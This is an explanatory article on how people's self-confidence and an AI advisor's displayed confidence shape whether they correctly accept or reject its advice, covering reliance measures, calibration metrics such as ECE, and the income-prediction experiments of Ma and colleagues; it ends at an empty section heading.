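# Confidence and correctness in human-AI decisions: how misplaced certainty leads people to follow wrong advice or reject right advice

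## Confidence, correctness and reliance on AI advice

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system suggests an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, software may propose a diagnosis to a doctor based on a scan, or recommend to a bank employee whether to approve a loan. This works best when the person can tell good suggestions from bad ones, but they usually can't check the correct answer when they decide. Their confidence in their own answer and the AI's apparent confidence in its suggestion are rough signals, and either can mislead them. A doctor who is certain of a wrong diagnosis may reject a correct suggestion, and one who doubts a correct diagnosis may accept a wrong suggestion.

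Researchers distinguish reliance, meaning what people do with advice, from trust, which is an attitude. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that following the advice is the best choice available.

### The judge-advisor procedure

Suppose a doctor checks a chest scan for a tumour and answers "no tumour" with a self-confidence of 70%, meaning a 70% probability that this initial answer is correct. The screen then shows the AI's suggestion, "tumour". Some experiments also show the AI's confidence, say 90%. The doctor gives a final answer, either keeping "no tumour" or switching to "tumour". A tissue sample later shows which answer was correct.

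In what psychologists call the judge-advisor procedure, an advisor makes a suggestion and a judge decides. Researchers often cite Sniezek and Buckley's *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995) for this procedure. In early studies, participants estimated a quantity, such as the year the Suez Canal opened, then saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. AI advisors came later, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* recounts.

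When answers are numerical, researchers can measure how far advice moves the person judging. The weight of advice is the distance from the initial to the final estimate, divided by the distance from the initial estimate to the advice. Someone who first estimates that two cities are 400 km apart, is advised 500 km and settles on 430 km has a weight of advice of 30/100, or 0.3, which is typical. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Averaging two independent, well-meant estimates usually improves accuracy, so participants would often have been more accurate if they had moved about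 halfway.

A yes-or-no question doesn't let people move partway towards the advice. A doctor must answer "tumour" or "no tumour", and only a confidence rating shows how close the decision was. In the experiments in *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024), participants rated their self-confidence on a slider from 50% to 100%. The minimum was 50% because anyone less sure than that of one answer should prefer the other.

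Researchers need the doctor's initial answer to tell whether the AI changed the doctor's mind or merely confirmed it. If the doctor and the AI both end up at "tumour", the final answer alone doesn't show which happened. Most researchers in the field now collect the initial answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experimental studies and found that 20 of them had people decide before seeing the advice.

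Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, ran a version of the procedure with 21 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Each watched 504 clips of growths from real examinations, diagnosed them and rated their confidence from very low to very high. At least two weeks later they diagnosed the same clips again, this time with the AI's opinion on the screen. On growths that the AI got right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 3.48 times what they had been without it. On growths that it got wrong, they fell to 0.54 times. The doctors did not escape the harm of bad advice, but they gained more from the good, and with the AI's help they outperformed both the AI and their own unaided diagnoses. (The long gap kept them from remembering their first answers. It also means that some of the changes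 may have been ordinary second thoughts.)

*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard Medical School in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone outperformed 78% of the radiologists on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, but its assistance did not improve their performance on average because they gave its output too little weight. The pairing worked best when the doctor was unsure and the AI was confident.

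### Four results of a disagreement

When a question has only two possible answers and the person and the AI disagree, exactly one of them is right. The person then keeps the initial answer or switches, so there are four possible results.

| | Person keeps the initial answer | Person switches to the AI's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answer correct, suggestion wrong | Correct self-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
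| Initial answer wrong, suggestion correct | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

The scheme comes from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) and leaves out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. If a person answers "tumour", receives the same answer from the AI and doesn't change theirs, we can't tell whose judgement they relied on.

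From the four results they build two measures. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong initial answers that people correct when the AI offers the right one. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct initial answers that people hold on to when the AI offers a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{RAIR} = \frac{\text{correct AI reliance}}{\text{correct AI reliance} + \text{incorrect self-reliance}}$$

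$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\text{correct self-reliance}}{\text{correct self-reliance} + \text{incorrect AI reliance}}$$

A perfect judge of advice would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR. Someone who always follows the AI scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse, so neither score means much on its own.

Schemmer and colleagues tried out these measures in an experiment in which about 200 people each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had an RAIR of 29.59% and an RSR of 71.87%. In other words, when the AI contradicted them, they gave up 30% of their wrong answers and 28% of their correct ones. This is roughly what would happen if they had switched at random in three disagreements out of ten, so Schemmer and colleagues seem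 too generous when they take the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. The participants' accuracy did not improve either, and was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it. A different group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the AI's verdict. They switched in 39% of the cases where switching was right and 31% of those where it was wrong, so they showed at least some ability to tell right advice from wrong.

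The level at which the two scores count as good enough is a matter of choice. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate when a person helped by the AI is more accurate than either is alone.

### Calibration

Confidence can help settle a disagreement only if it is related to correctness. The usual standard is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers over many answers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The definition works just as well for people, and Ma and colleagues use it that way.

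The most common measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues credit to Naeini and colleagues (2015). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. For *n* answers in *M* bins, where $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin *m*:

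$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here acc is the share of correct answers in the bin and conf the average confidence. Take an invented doctor who has read 100 scans without help and got 72 of them right:

| Average self-confidence in the bin | Scans | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 5 points | 1.0 |
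| 80% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 95% | 50 | 38 | 76% | 19 points | 9.5 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 13.5 percentage points, or 0.135. Most of it comes from the scans on which the doctor felt most confident.

The ECE depends on how the scans are binned. If all 100 scans went into a single bin, the ECE would drop to 11.5 points, the difference between the doctor's average confidence of 83.5% and accuracy of 72%, because the slight underconfidence in the lowest bin would cancel some of the overconfidence elsewhere. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) includes a proof that, without sampling noise, grouping can hide miscalibration in this way but never add to it. Real samples are noisy, and using more bins makes the noise worse. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) gives an example with nine predictions in which going from five bins to ten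 leaves half of the bins empty.

This is a problem for experiments on people, who answer far fewer questions than a computer model can. Participants in the first experiment by Ma and colleagues judged 20 cases each. If one person's answers were spread evenly over five bins, each bin would hold four answers, and its accuracy could only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. A perfectly calibrated person who was 60% sure of all four would still show a gap of at least 10 points between confidence and accuracy. One participant's ECE is therefore a rough estimate, and comparisons between groups deserve more weight.

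Confidence can also be useless when ECE is low. In Pavlovic's example, a model sees ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and answers "cat" every time with a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so users can't tell from it which answers to doubt. Metacognitive sensitivity, a different property, is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

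Calibration describes a set of answers and hardly makes sense for a single one. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 is off by 0.3 or 0.7, and only a confidence of 0 or 1 could be exactly right. The same is true of overconfidence. The doctor in the table is overconfident because their average confidence is 11.5 points above their accuracy. But a perfectly calibrated doctor who is 95% sure of each of 100 diagnoses should expect about five to be wrong, and those errors would not make the doctor overconfident. Ma and colleagues nevertheless call any single answer that is sure and wrong "over-confident". Their broader term, "mismatch", covers both sure answers that are wrong and unsure answers that are right, and it is less likely to suggest a fault in the person.

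### Two meanings of over-reliance

Over-reliance loosely means following AI advice that one should have rejected, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that one should have followed. Studies measure them with different formulas, and the choice of formula can reverse a conclusion.

Let the same doctor go through the same 100 scans with an AI that is right on 80 of them:

| AI's suggestion | Initial answer | Scans | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
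|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Correct | Correct | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Correct | Wrong | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Ma and colleagues define over-reliance as the share of wrong-advice cases in which the person's final answer is also wrong. For this doctor that is 11 out of 20, or 55%. The doctor had already misread eight of those 11 scans before seeing the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues count only switches away from a correct initial answer. The doctor made three such switches in the 12 scans where one was possible, or 25%.

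The two measures of under-reliance differ in the opposite direction. Ma and colleagues divide wrong final answers after correct advice by all cases of correct advice, which gives 8 out of 80, or 10%. Schemmer and colleagues count only the 20 cases where the doctor needed the correct advice, and the doctor rejected it in 8 of them, or 40%. The doctor therefore relies far too heavily on the AI by Ma and colleagues' formulas, whereas rejecting correct advice is the bigger problem by Schemmer and colleagues' formulas. Both sets of formulas are applied to the same 100 final answers, of which 81 are correct, one more than the AI got right alone.

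Raees and Papangelis list another version, which divides by all initial disagreements, whichever side was right. There are 32 here, so over-reliance is 3/32, about 9%, and under-reliance is 8/32, or 25%. The 22 studies they examine also differ in what they count. Ten compare the final answer with the advice, ten follow Schemmer and colleagues, and two classify the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental.

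The broad count works in experiments that never ask for an initial answer, and it includes every patient who leaves with a wrong diagnosis after wrong advice. It may also capture a harm that the narrow count misses, since a doctor who would otherwise have reconsidered a mistake may stick with it when the AI gives the same answer. But the broad count can't show how many of those errors the AI caused. Schemmer and colleagues see an ethical difference between an AI that leads a doctor to abandon the right diagnosis and one that repeats a mistake the doctor had already made. Their narrow count is more informative for studying how people weigh advice.

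## The combinations of confidence and correctness

Measures of over-reliance and under-reliance do not include confidence. Abandoning a correct diagnosis counts as one error whether the doctor was guessing or certain, and whether the AI displayed 55% or 99% confidence. Ma and colleagues sort disagreements by both confidence and correctness because they suspect that the same error has different causes in hesitant and confident people.

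### From one answer to sixteen combinations

The framework starts with a single answer, which may be the person's or the AI's:

| Confidence | Correctness | Match or mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| High | Correct | Match |
| High | Wrong | Mismatch ("over-confident") |
| Low | Correct | Mismatch ("under-confident") |
| Low | Wrong | Match |

A matched answer can still be wrong, because low confidence in a wrong answer is a fair warning. Low confidence in a correct answer is a mismatch, since it may lead someone to reject the answer.

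The person's answer can be in any of these four states, and so can the AI's, which makes sixteen combinations. On a two-option question, the person and the AI agree in the eight combinations where both are right or both are wrong, and disagree in the other eight. Ma and colleagues concentrate on the disagreements because people who see their own answer repeated tend to keep it, even when it is wrong. On questions with more options, both can be wrong and still disagree. If the correct answer is A, the person may say B and the AI D, and then neither keeping B nor switching to D gives the right answer.

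*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) also uses eight patterns, but defines them only by whether the initial answer, the AI's suggestion and the final answer were each right or wrong. In one pattern, a right initial answer is followed by a wrong suggestion and a wrong final answer. The paper associates this pattern with automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. The pattern includes both a doctor who gave up a firm diagnosis and one who gave up a guess, though only the first is a clear case of deferring too much.

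### The eight disagreements

The table uses Ma and colleagues' numbering. "High" and "low" refer to confidence.

| Cell | Person | AI | Pull on the person | Error that threatens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low, correct | Low, wrong | Weak in both directions | Incorrect AI reliance |
| 2 | Low, correct | High, wrong | Strong towards the AI | Incorrect AI reliance |
| 3 | High, correct | Low, wrong | Strong towards own answer | Incorrect AI reliance, but unlikely |
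| 4 | High, correct | High, wrong | Strong in both directions | Incorrect AI reliance |
| 5 | High, wrong | Low, correct | Strong towards own answer | Incorrect self-reliance |
| 6 | High, wrong | High, correct | Strong in both directions | Incorrect self-reliance |
| 7 | Low, wrong | Low, correct | Weak in both directions | Incorrect self-reliance |
| 8 | Low, wrong | High, correct | Strong towards the AI | Incorrect self-reliance, but unlikely |

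In an example of cells 1 to 4, a doctor correctly reads a lung scan as healthy, but the AI marks it as "tumour". In cell 1, the image is blurred, and the doctor is 60% sure there is no tumour, while the AI displays 55% confidence in its answer. In cell 2, the doctor is a trainee who is 55% sure, and the AI has mistaken an old scar for a growth and displays 95%. In cell 3, a specialist who remembers the scar from an earlier scan is 95% sure, while the AI displays 60%. In cell 4, the specialist and the AI are both at 95%.

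In cells 5 to 8, a bank employee has to predict whether a self-employed applicant will repay a loan. The AI correctly predicts that the applicant will repay, but the employee expects a default. In cells 5 and 6, the employee is 95% sure, having seen several self-employed borrowers default. The AI displays 60% confidence in cell 5 and 95% in cell 6, where the two disagree and are equally confident. In cells 7 and 8, the employee is only 55% sure. The AI displays 60% in cell 7 and 95% in cell 8, which makes it easy for the employee to switch to the AI's prediction.

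The "pull" column lists predictions by Ma and colleagues. They expect unsure people to give up correct answers more readily than sure people do, and sure people to keep wrong ones. They also expect high AI confidence to make people more likely to accept a suggestion, and low AI confidence to make them less likely to, whether or not the suggestion is right. Later evidence supports the prediction about self-confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of initial confidence was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer.

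The person knows both confidence levels but not who is right, so some of the cells look the same to them. An unsure person facing a confident AI may be in cell 2 or cell 8. The trainee in the first example should keep their answer and the bank employee in the last should switch, but neither can tell which situation they are in. Likewise, cell 1 looks like cell 7, cell 3 like cell 5, and cell 4 like cell 6. The person is inclined to make the same choice in both cells of a pair, and that choice leads to the right answer in at most one of them.

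### What the number of mismatches implies

When a person and an AI disagree on a two-option question, one of them is right. If each one's confidence matches its correctness, the right party is sure and the wrong party is unsure, so the more confident party is right. If both are mismatched, the more confident party is wrong. If only one is mismatched, they are equally confident. Both are unsure when the mismatched party is right, and both are sure when it is wrong.

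How often each of these happens depends on the parties. Suppose a person and an AI answer 400 two-option questions. Each is unsure on half of them, with a confidence of 60%, and sure on the other half, with a confidence of 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, and how one does on a question is unrelated to how the other does. On average they disagree on 150 questions:

| Mismatches | Cells | More confident party | Disagreements |
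|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 8 | Right | 72 |
| One | 1, 4, 6, 7 | Tie | 66 |
| Two | 2, 5 | Wrong | 12 |

Someone who always follows the more confident party, and tosses a coin when the two are equally confident, makes 45 errors here, 33 on the ties and 12 where neither party's confidence matches their correctness. The error rate is therefore 0% with no mismatch, 50% with one and 100% with two, although both parties are perfectly calibrated and the choices are sensible. Ma and colleagues found that people made more errors when their confidence and correctness were mismatched. This is good evidence that confidence guides people's choices, but a perfectly calibrated group would produce the same result, so it doesn't show on its own that people's confidence needs correcting.

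### Following the more confident party

Psychologists call the rule of following the more confident member "maximum confidence slating". Cau and Spano (2025), in *Beyond Awareness*, describe a version for a person and an AI in which the more confident member's answer automatically becomes the joint decision. Ma and colleagues recommend the rule as a rational choice when both the person and the AI are well calibrated.

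The reason is simple. Let *h* be the probability that the person's initial answer is right and *a* the probability that the AI's suggestion is right. If their errors are independent, the person is right and the AI wrong with probability $h(1-a)$, and the AI is right and the person wrong with probability $(1-h)a$. On a two-option question these are the only ways to disagree. Once they have disagreed, the probability that the person is right is

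$$P(\text{person right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{h(1-a)}{h(1-a) + (1-h)a}$$

Suppose a person is 65% sure of an answer, an AI displays 90% confidence in its own, and both are well calibrated. In 1,000 such cases they disagree 380 times, and the person is right in 65 of those disagreements and the AI in 315. The person had good reason to be 65% sure before seeing the AI's answer, but the disagreement lowers the chance that the initial answer is right to 65/380, or about 17%. Switching is clearly the better choice, though it will still be wrong about one time in six.

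The formula gives more than one half exactly when *h* is greater than *a*, which is the rule of following whoever is more confident. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues more generally that a person whose self-confidence stays the same from case to case does best by keeping their own answer when the AI's confidence is below a switch point and taking the AI's answer when it is above. The switch point is the confidence level at which the AI becomes more accurate than the person. If the AI is calibrated and the person is right 65% of the time, the switch point is 65%. If the AI is right only 65% of the time when it displays 80% confidence, the switch point moves up to 80%, and someone who knows this can still use the AI's confidence well.

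Independence is a strong assumption. Campagner and colleagues use a version of it as a baseline, in which neither party sees the other's answer before giving its own. They accept that it may not hold in many real deployments. Even two parties who never communicate may find the same cases hard, which would correlate their errors. Correlated errors change the 0.17, but they don't change which party is more likely to be correct, as long as *h* and *a* are still the right probabilities once both confidence levels are known.

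That last condition can fail even when both parties are calibrated. Suppose an AI displays 80% confidence on each of 200 scans and is right on 160 of them. The doctor is 70% sure on 100 of the scans and right on 70 of those, and is 90% sure on the other 100 and right on 90. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the AI could be right on only 65 of the first 100 scans and on 95 of the other 100. The rule would then select the AI on the first 100, where the doctor is more accurate, and the doctor on the other 100, where the AI is more accurate.

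In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) consider policies under which higher confidence never makes a decision-maker less willing to act. For example, a doctor who would give a treatment when both the doctor and the AI are 70% confident that it will help would also give it at 80%. They prove that in infinitely many possible settings, no such policy is the best one, even though the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated. This happens because calibration averages over everything the doctor may know. A doctor who has seen the patient's history has information that the AI lacks, so when the AI is 80% confident, the actual chance that the treatment will help can depend on how sure the doctor is.

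### Tests of the rule on people

In *Does interaction matter?*, Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014) calculated how well 29 pairs of men would have done on a visual task if they had always taken the more confident member's answer. In each of 256 trials, both members of a pair watched two brief displays, judged which one contained a pattern of slightly higher contrast, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

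Taking the more confident man's answer outperformed the stronger man alone if his partner's sensitivity to contrast was more than about 60% of his own. In less equal pairs, this rule did worse than the stronger man, because the weaker man was sometimes more confident without being more reliable. The men also settled their disagreements themselves, some by talking and some by looking at each other's confidence ratings. Evenly matched pairs did about as well this way as they would have done with the rule, and unequal pairs did better. They tended to side with the man whose confidence was the better guide to his accuracy, a difference the rule ignores. A person working with a much more accurate AI is also in an unequal pair, and an overconfident person who follows the rule will overrule the AI too often.

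The rule also fails on questions that mislead most people. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* describes experiments on two-option questions in which participants were more confident in answers that more of them chose. When the popular answer was wrong, more confident people were less likely to be right. One explanation is that people recall several cues, choose the answer that most cues support, and feel more confident the more the cues agree.

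Suppose five cues come to mind, and on a misleading question each has only a 30% chance of pointing to the right answer. All five point to the wrong answer about 17% of the time and to the right answer about 0.2% of the time, so a person whose cues all agree is right about once in 70 cases. A person whose cues split three to two is less confident but is right 30% of the time, although both people are usually wrong. *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* applies the same model to expert decisions and calls such cases "wicked" and the ordinary ones "kind". Confidence remains a useful guide overall if most cases in a field are kind, but an expert facing a single case isn't told which type it is.

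### Mismatch in hindsight

The main objection to the framework is that nobody can know whether an answer is mismatched until the correct answer comes out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, raise this objection against the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They ask whether seeing the world's best doctor was inappropriate if the outcome was unlucky. They also imagine two identical loan applications for which an AI makes the same prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so relying on the AI was "appropriate" for one application and "inappropriate" for the other.

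Mismatch has the same defect. If the AI predicts with high confidence that both borrowers will repay, its prediction for the one who defaults is mismatched. If its confidence is low, its prediction for the one who repays is mismatched instead.

Well-calibrated advisers therefore produce mismatches as a matter of course. Ma and colleagues provide an example in the 20 cases that they chose for their income-prediction experiments. They selected the cases so that the AI's confidence would be well calibrated:

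| AI confidence | Cases | Correct | Wrong | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (60% on average) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| High (90% on average) | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Accuracy equals average confidence in both rows, yet 7 of the 20 suggestions are mismatched, and 6 of those are correct suggestions with low confidence. Such mismatches are hard to avoid on a two-option question, because an answer with a calibrated confidence above 50% is more likely to be right than wrong, and every low-confidence answer that turns out right is a mismatch. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that calibration can't eliminate mismatches, but they expect a well-calibrated AI to produce far more matches than mismatches. In their own 20 cases, there are 13 matches and 7 mismatches, and most of the low-confidence suggestions are mismatched.

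Minimising mismatches would make the AI less useful. If it displayed high confidence on all 20 cases, mismatches would fall from seven to five, because only its wrong suggestions would be mismatched. But users would lose their only way to tell the safer suggestions from the doubtful ones.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) calls a single suggestion "calibrated" if it is matched and "miscalibrated" if it is mismatched, which adds to the confusion. Its simulated AI gave 20 suggestions on logic puzzles, of which eight were matched, seven mismatched and five had medium confidence. The seven mismatches make up the experiment's "miscalibrated" condition, but the AI in Ma and colleagues' experiments also had seven mismatches in 20 and was well calibrated. Confidence was a much poorer guide to correctness in the puzzles, where nearly half of the suggestions with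 high or low confidence were mismatched.

Fok and Weld would judge people by their strategy. They consider reliance appropriate if the person follows whichever party is more likely to be right, given what anyone could know at the time. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is uncertain and accepts the AI's answer, the choice was good even if this is one of the AI's rare mistakes. By the same standard, the person who was 65% sure and switched to an AI at 90% relied on it appropriately, even in the one case out of six where the switch led to a wrong answer.

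Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a measure in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always follows whichever of the human and the AI is more likely to be right. People fall short of this ideal through what they call reliance loss (following the AI too often or too seldom) and discrimination loss (following it in the wrong cases).

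Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 scans. The AI has an 80% chance of being right on 60 of them and a 30% chance on the other 40. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI only on the 60 and gets 76 right on average. A doctor who follows the AI on 60 scans picked at random gets 52 right on average, and the 24 lost answers are all discrimination loss. A doctor who follows the AI on only 30 scans, all from the 60 where the AI is more likely to be right, gets 58 right on average and suffers only reliance loss. The first doctor needs help telling good advice from bad, while the second needs to follow the AI more often.

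In reply to the hindsight objection, Ma and colleagues say that the grid is mainly for diagnosing problems after the fact. Designers can sort past decisions into the cells once the correct answers are known. If most of the trouble comes from mismatches on the AI's side, they can improve the model's calibration. If it comes from the users' side, they can help users judge their own answers better. A hospital could do this with last year's scans and biopsy results, without anyone having to recognise a mismatch while reading a scan.

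A count of mismatches is hard to interpret without knowing how many to expect. The invented doctor described earlier read 100 scans with a self-confidence of 60%, 80% or 95% and had an ECE of 13.5 percentage points. If anything above 75% counts as high confidence, the doctor has 34 mismatches: 13 unsure answers that were right and 21 sure answers that were wrong. A perfectly calibrated doctor with the same confidence ratings would average 20.5. Only the excess of 13.5 is a sign of poor calibration, so a designer who treated all 34 as faults would also be trying to fix ordinary uncertainty. The excess equals the ECE here because this doctor is underconfident when unsure and overconfident when sure, and both faults add mismatches, whereas being overconfident when unsure would lower the count.

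### Where high confidence begins

The number of mismatches also depends on the threshold between high and low confidence. Ma and colleagues think the right threshold varies with the task, and mention that earlier studies used the mean or the median. For their 20 cases, they divided the AI's confidence at 75%, halfway between a guess and certainty on a two-option question. There is no agreed standard, and Fregosi and colleagues point out that one study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium. They avoided the problem by showing people the words "high", "medium" and "low" without numbers.

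If we move the invented doctor's threshold from 75% to 85%, the 30 scans with a self-confidence of 80% change from sure to unsure. The doctor was right on 21 of them and wrong on nine, so nine mismatches disappear and 21 new ones appear. The total rises from 34 to 46, although the doctor's diagnoses and confidence ratings stay the same.

Whether a person is classified as overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated also depends on the cut-off chosen. In an experiment with 128 participants, Cau and Spano's cut-off classified 90.6% as overconfident. A more lenient one would have moved some of them into the well-calibrated group.

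Sorting confidence into two levels also hides the size of the gap between the person and the AI. By the formula for disagreements, a person at 80% who disagrees with an AI at 95% has a 17% chance of being right, yet a threshold of 75% makes this a tie because both count as sure. A person at 74% who disagrees with an AI at 76% has a nearly even chance of being right, at 47%, but the grid classes the person as unsure and the AI as sure. Guo, Wu and colleagues similarly criticize labelling reliance as simply right or wrong, because choosing the party less likely to be right matters little when the two have almost equal chances and a great deal when their chances are far apart.

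Ma and colleagues agree that two levels are too coarse and suggest comparing the person's confidence directly with the AI's. If the AI displays 55%, a self-confidence of 65% could count as high. In the two-level grid both parties are unsure and the rule gives no answer, but by the formula the person has a 60% chance of being right, so keeping the initial answer is slightly better. Comparing the numbers removes nearly all ties. It also changes what mismatch means, since a self-confidence of 65% would count as high against an AI at 55% and low against one at 90%.

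They also suggest measuring degrees of matching, so that a correct answer given with 95% confidence counts as better matched than one given with 85%. The Brier score, an older measure they mention, does something similar. It counts each answer as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then averages the squared difference between that number and the confidence, so a lower Brier score is better. If the AI in their 20 cases displayed exactly 60% on the low-confidence cases and 90% on the others, its Brier score would be 0.165. If it displayed 100% every time, it would have two fewer mismatches but a worse Brier score of 0.25.

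## The income-prediction studies

Ma and colleagues ran three online experiments to test their ideas about confidence. In each, participants read a profile and judged whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. The profile gave the person's age, years of education, type of employer, occupation, marital status, gender, race and weekly working hours. The profiles came from Adult Income, a public dataset of 48,842 people, so the researchers knew the correct answers.

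The task suits an experiment because anyone can attempt it and mistakes hurt nobody. Earlier work had also found that lay people's confidence in their answers could be poorly calibrated, which left room for improvement. But unlike a doctor reading a scan, participants had no professional judgement to defend and little at stake beyond a $1 bonus for getting more than 90% right.

The AI was a logistic regression, a statistical model that gives each fact a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. The researchers trained it on 70% of the dataset and took the experimental profiles from the rest. They chose it because its probabilities tend to be well calibrated, so any problems with confidence would come mainly from the people. The model was right on 15 of the 20 profiles (75%), although seven of its suggestions were mismatched.

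### Reliance without training

In the first study, 94 participants in the United States judged 20 profiles each. They gave an initial answer, rated their self-confidence, saw the AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. Fifty of them also saw the AI's confidence, and 44 did not.

For the 50 participants who saw it, Ma and colleagues took the cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, sorted them by whether each one's confidence matched the correctness of their answer, and counted the wrong final answers. When the AI's confidence was matched, people made significantly more errors if their own confidence was mismatched than if it was matched. They also made more errors when both were mismatched than when both were matched. When Ma and colleagues sorted the cases by the person's confidence match alone, they again found more wrong final answers after mismatched initial answers.

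Ma and colleagues read this as evidence that mismatched self-confidence leads to incorrect reliance, although perfectly calibrated people would show the same pattern. It is more telling that, even when both the person's and the AI's confidence matched their correctness, some participants went against the more confident party, which was right. The researchers suspect that people may also misjudge what the AI's confidence means, and suggest that future training cover this too.

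Ma and colleagues also compared ECE with over-reliance and under-reliance across all 94 participants, without sorting single answers. They define over-reliance as how often a person's final answer was wrong after wrong advice, and under-reliance as how often it was wrong after correct advice. People with a higher ECE tended to show more of both. The rank correlation was 0.343 with over-reliance and 0.404 with under-reliance, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that both measures put people in the same order.

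Showing the AI's confidence did not significantly change accuracy or the participants' own calibration. Participants who saw it over-relied on the AI less but under-relied on it more, perhaps because the percentages reminded them that the AI could be wrong. The AI gave 15 correct suggestions and five wrong ones, so participants who were generally wary had three times as many opportunities to reject a correct suggestion as a wrong one.

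### Poor self-assessment or poor accuracy

The correlations may arise because some people are worse at guessing incomes, which raises all three scores. They don't necessarily show that people who can't judge their own answers use advice badly. A person's ECE is never smaller than the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy. Among overconfident people with the same average confidence, the less accurate therefore tend to have a higher ECE. They also start with more wrong answers, some of which remain among their final answers.

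Consider two invented participants, Ann and Ben, who both have an average self-confidence of 80%. Both keep their answer when the AI agrees with them, and both switch in a random 30% of disagreements. The only difference is that Ann's initial answers are right 80% of the time and Ben's 60%, whether or not the AI is right:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Lowest possible ECE | 0 | 0.20 |
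| Over-reliance | 44% | 58% |
| Under-reliance | 14% | 28% |

When the advice is wrong, for example, Ann starts with a wrong answer in 20% of cases and gives up a correct one in another 24% (30% of 80%), so she ends up wrong in 44%. She and Ben treat advice the same way, and they would score the same on RAIR and RSR, the narrower measures of Schemmer and colleagues. Yet Ben does worse on over-reliance and under-reliance, and probably on ECE. A group of people like them could produce both correlations without any link between self-assessment and the use of advice.

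Chance affects the correlation in the same direction. Twenty answers give only a rough idea of someone's calibration, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) states that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more. Such noise normally weakens a correlation, but here all three scores come from the same 20 profiles, so someone who is unlucky on a few of them will tend to have both a higher ECE and more wrong final answers.

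Ma and colleagues concede part of this, writing that correlation is not causation and that expertise, trust in AI and cognitive biases may also affect reliance. They also acknowledge that their over-reliance and under-reliance scores depend on how well people do the task alone.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) describes an earlier image-classification experiment that compared participants of equal ability. Those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. Calibration therefore probably matters apart from ability, although people who differ in calibration may differ in other ways too.

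Martin also analysed data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own tended to improve more with the AI, and this relation became stronger and statistically significant when Martin accounted for calibration. A study that measures only ability or only calibration can therefore misjudge the effect of the one it measures.

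*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* applied a similar control to single answers. It found that confident people were less willing to switch, after accounting for whether the initial answer and the AI's suggestion were each correct. So confidence seems to affect switching even among answers that are equally right or wrong. But the analysis covers only 206 disagreements from 27 people, and it doesn't show that better-calibrated people make better choices about when to switch.

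### Three ways to train self-confidence

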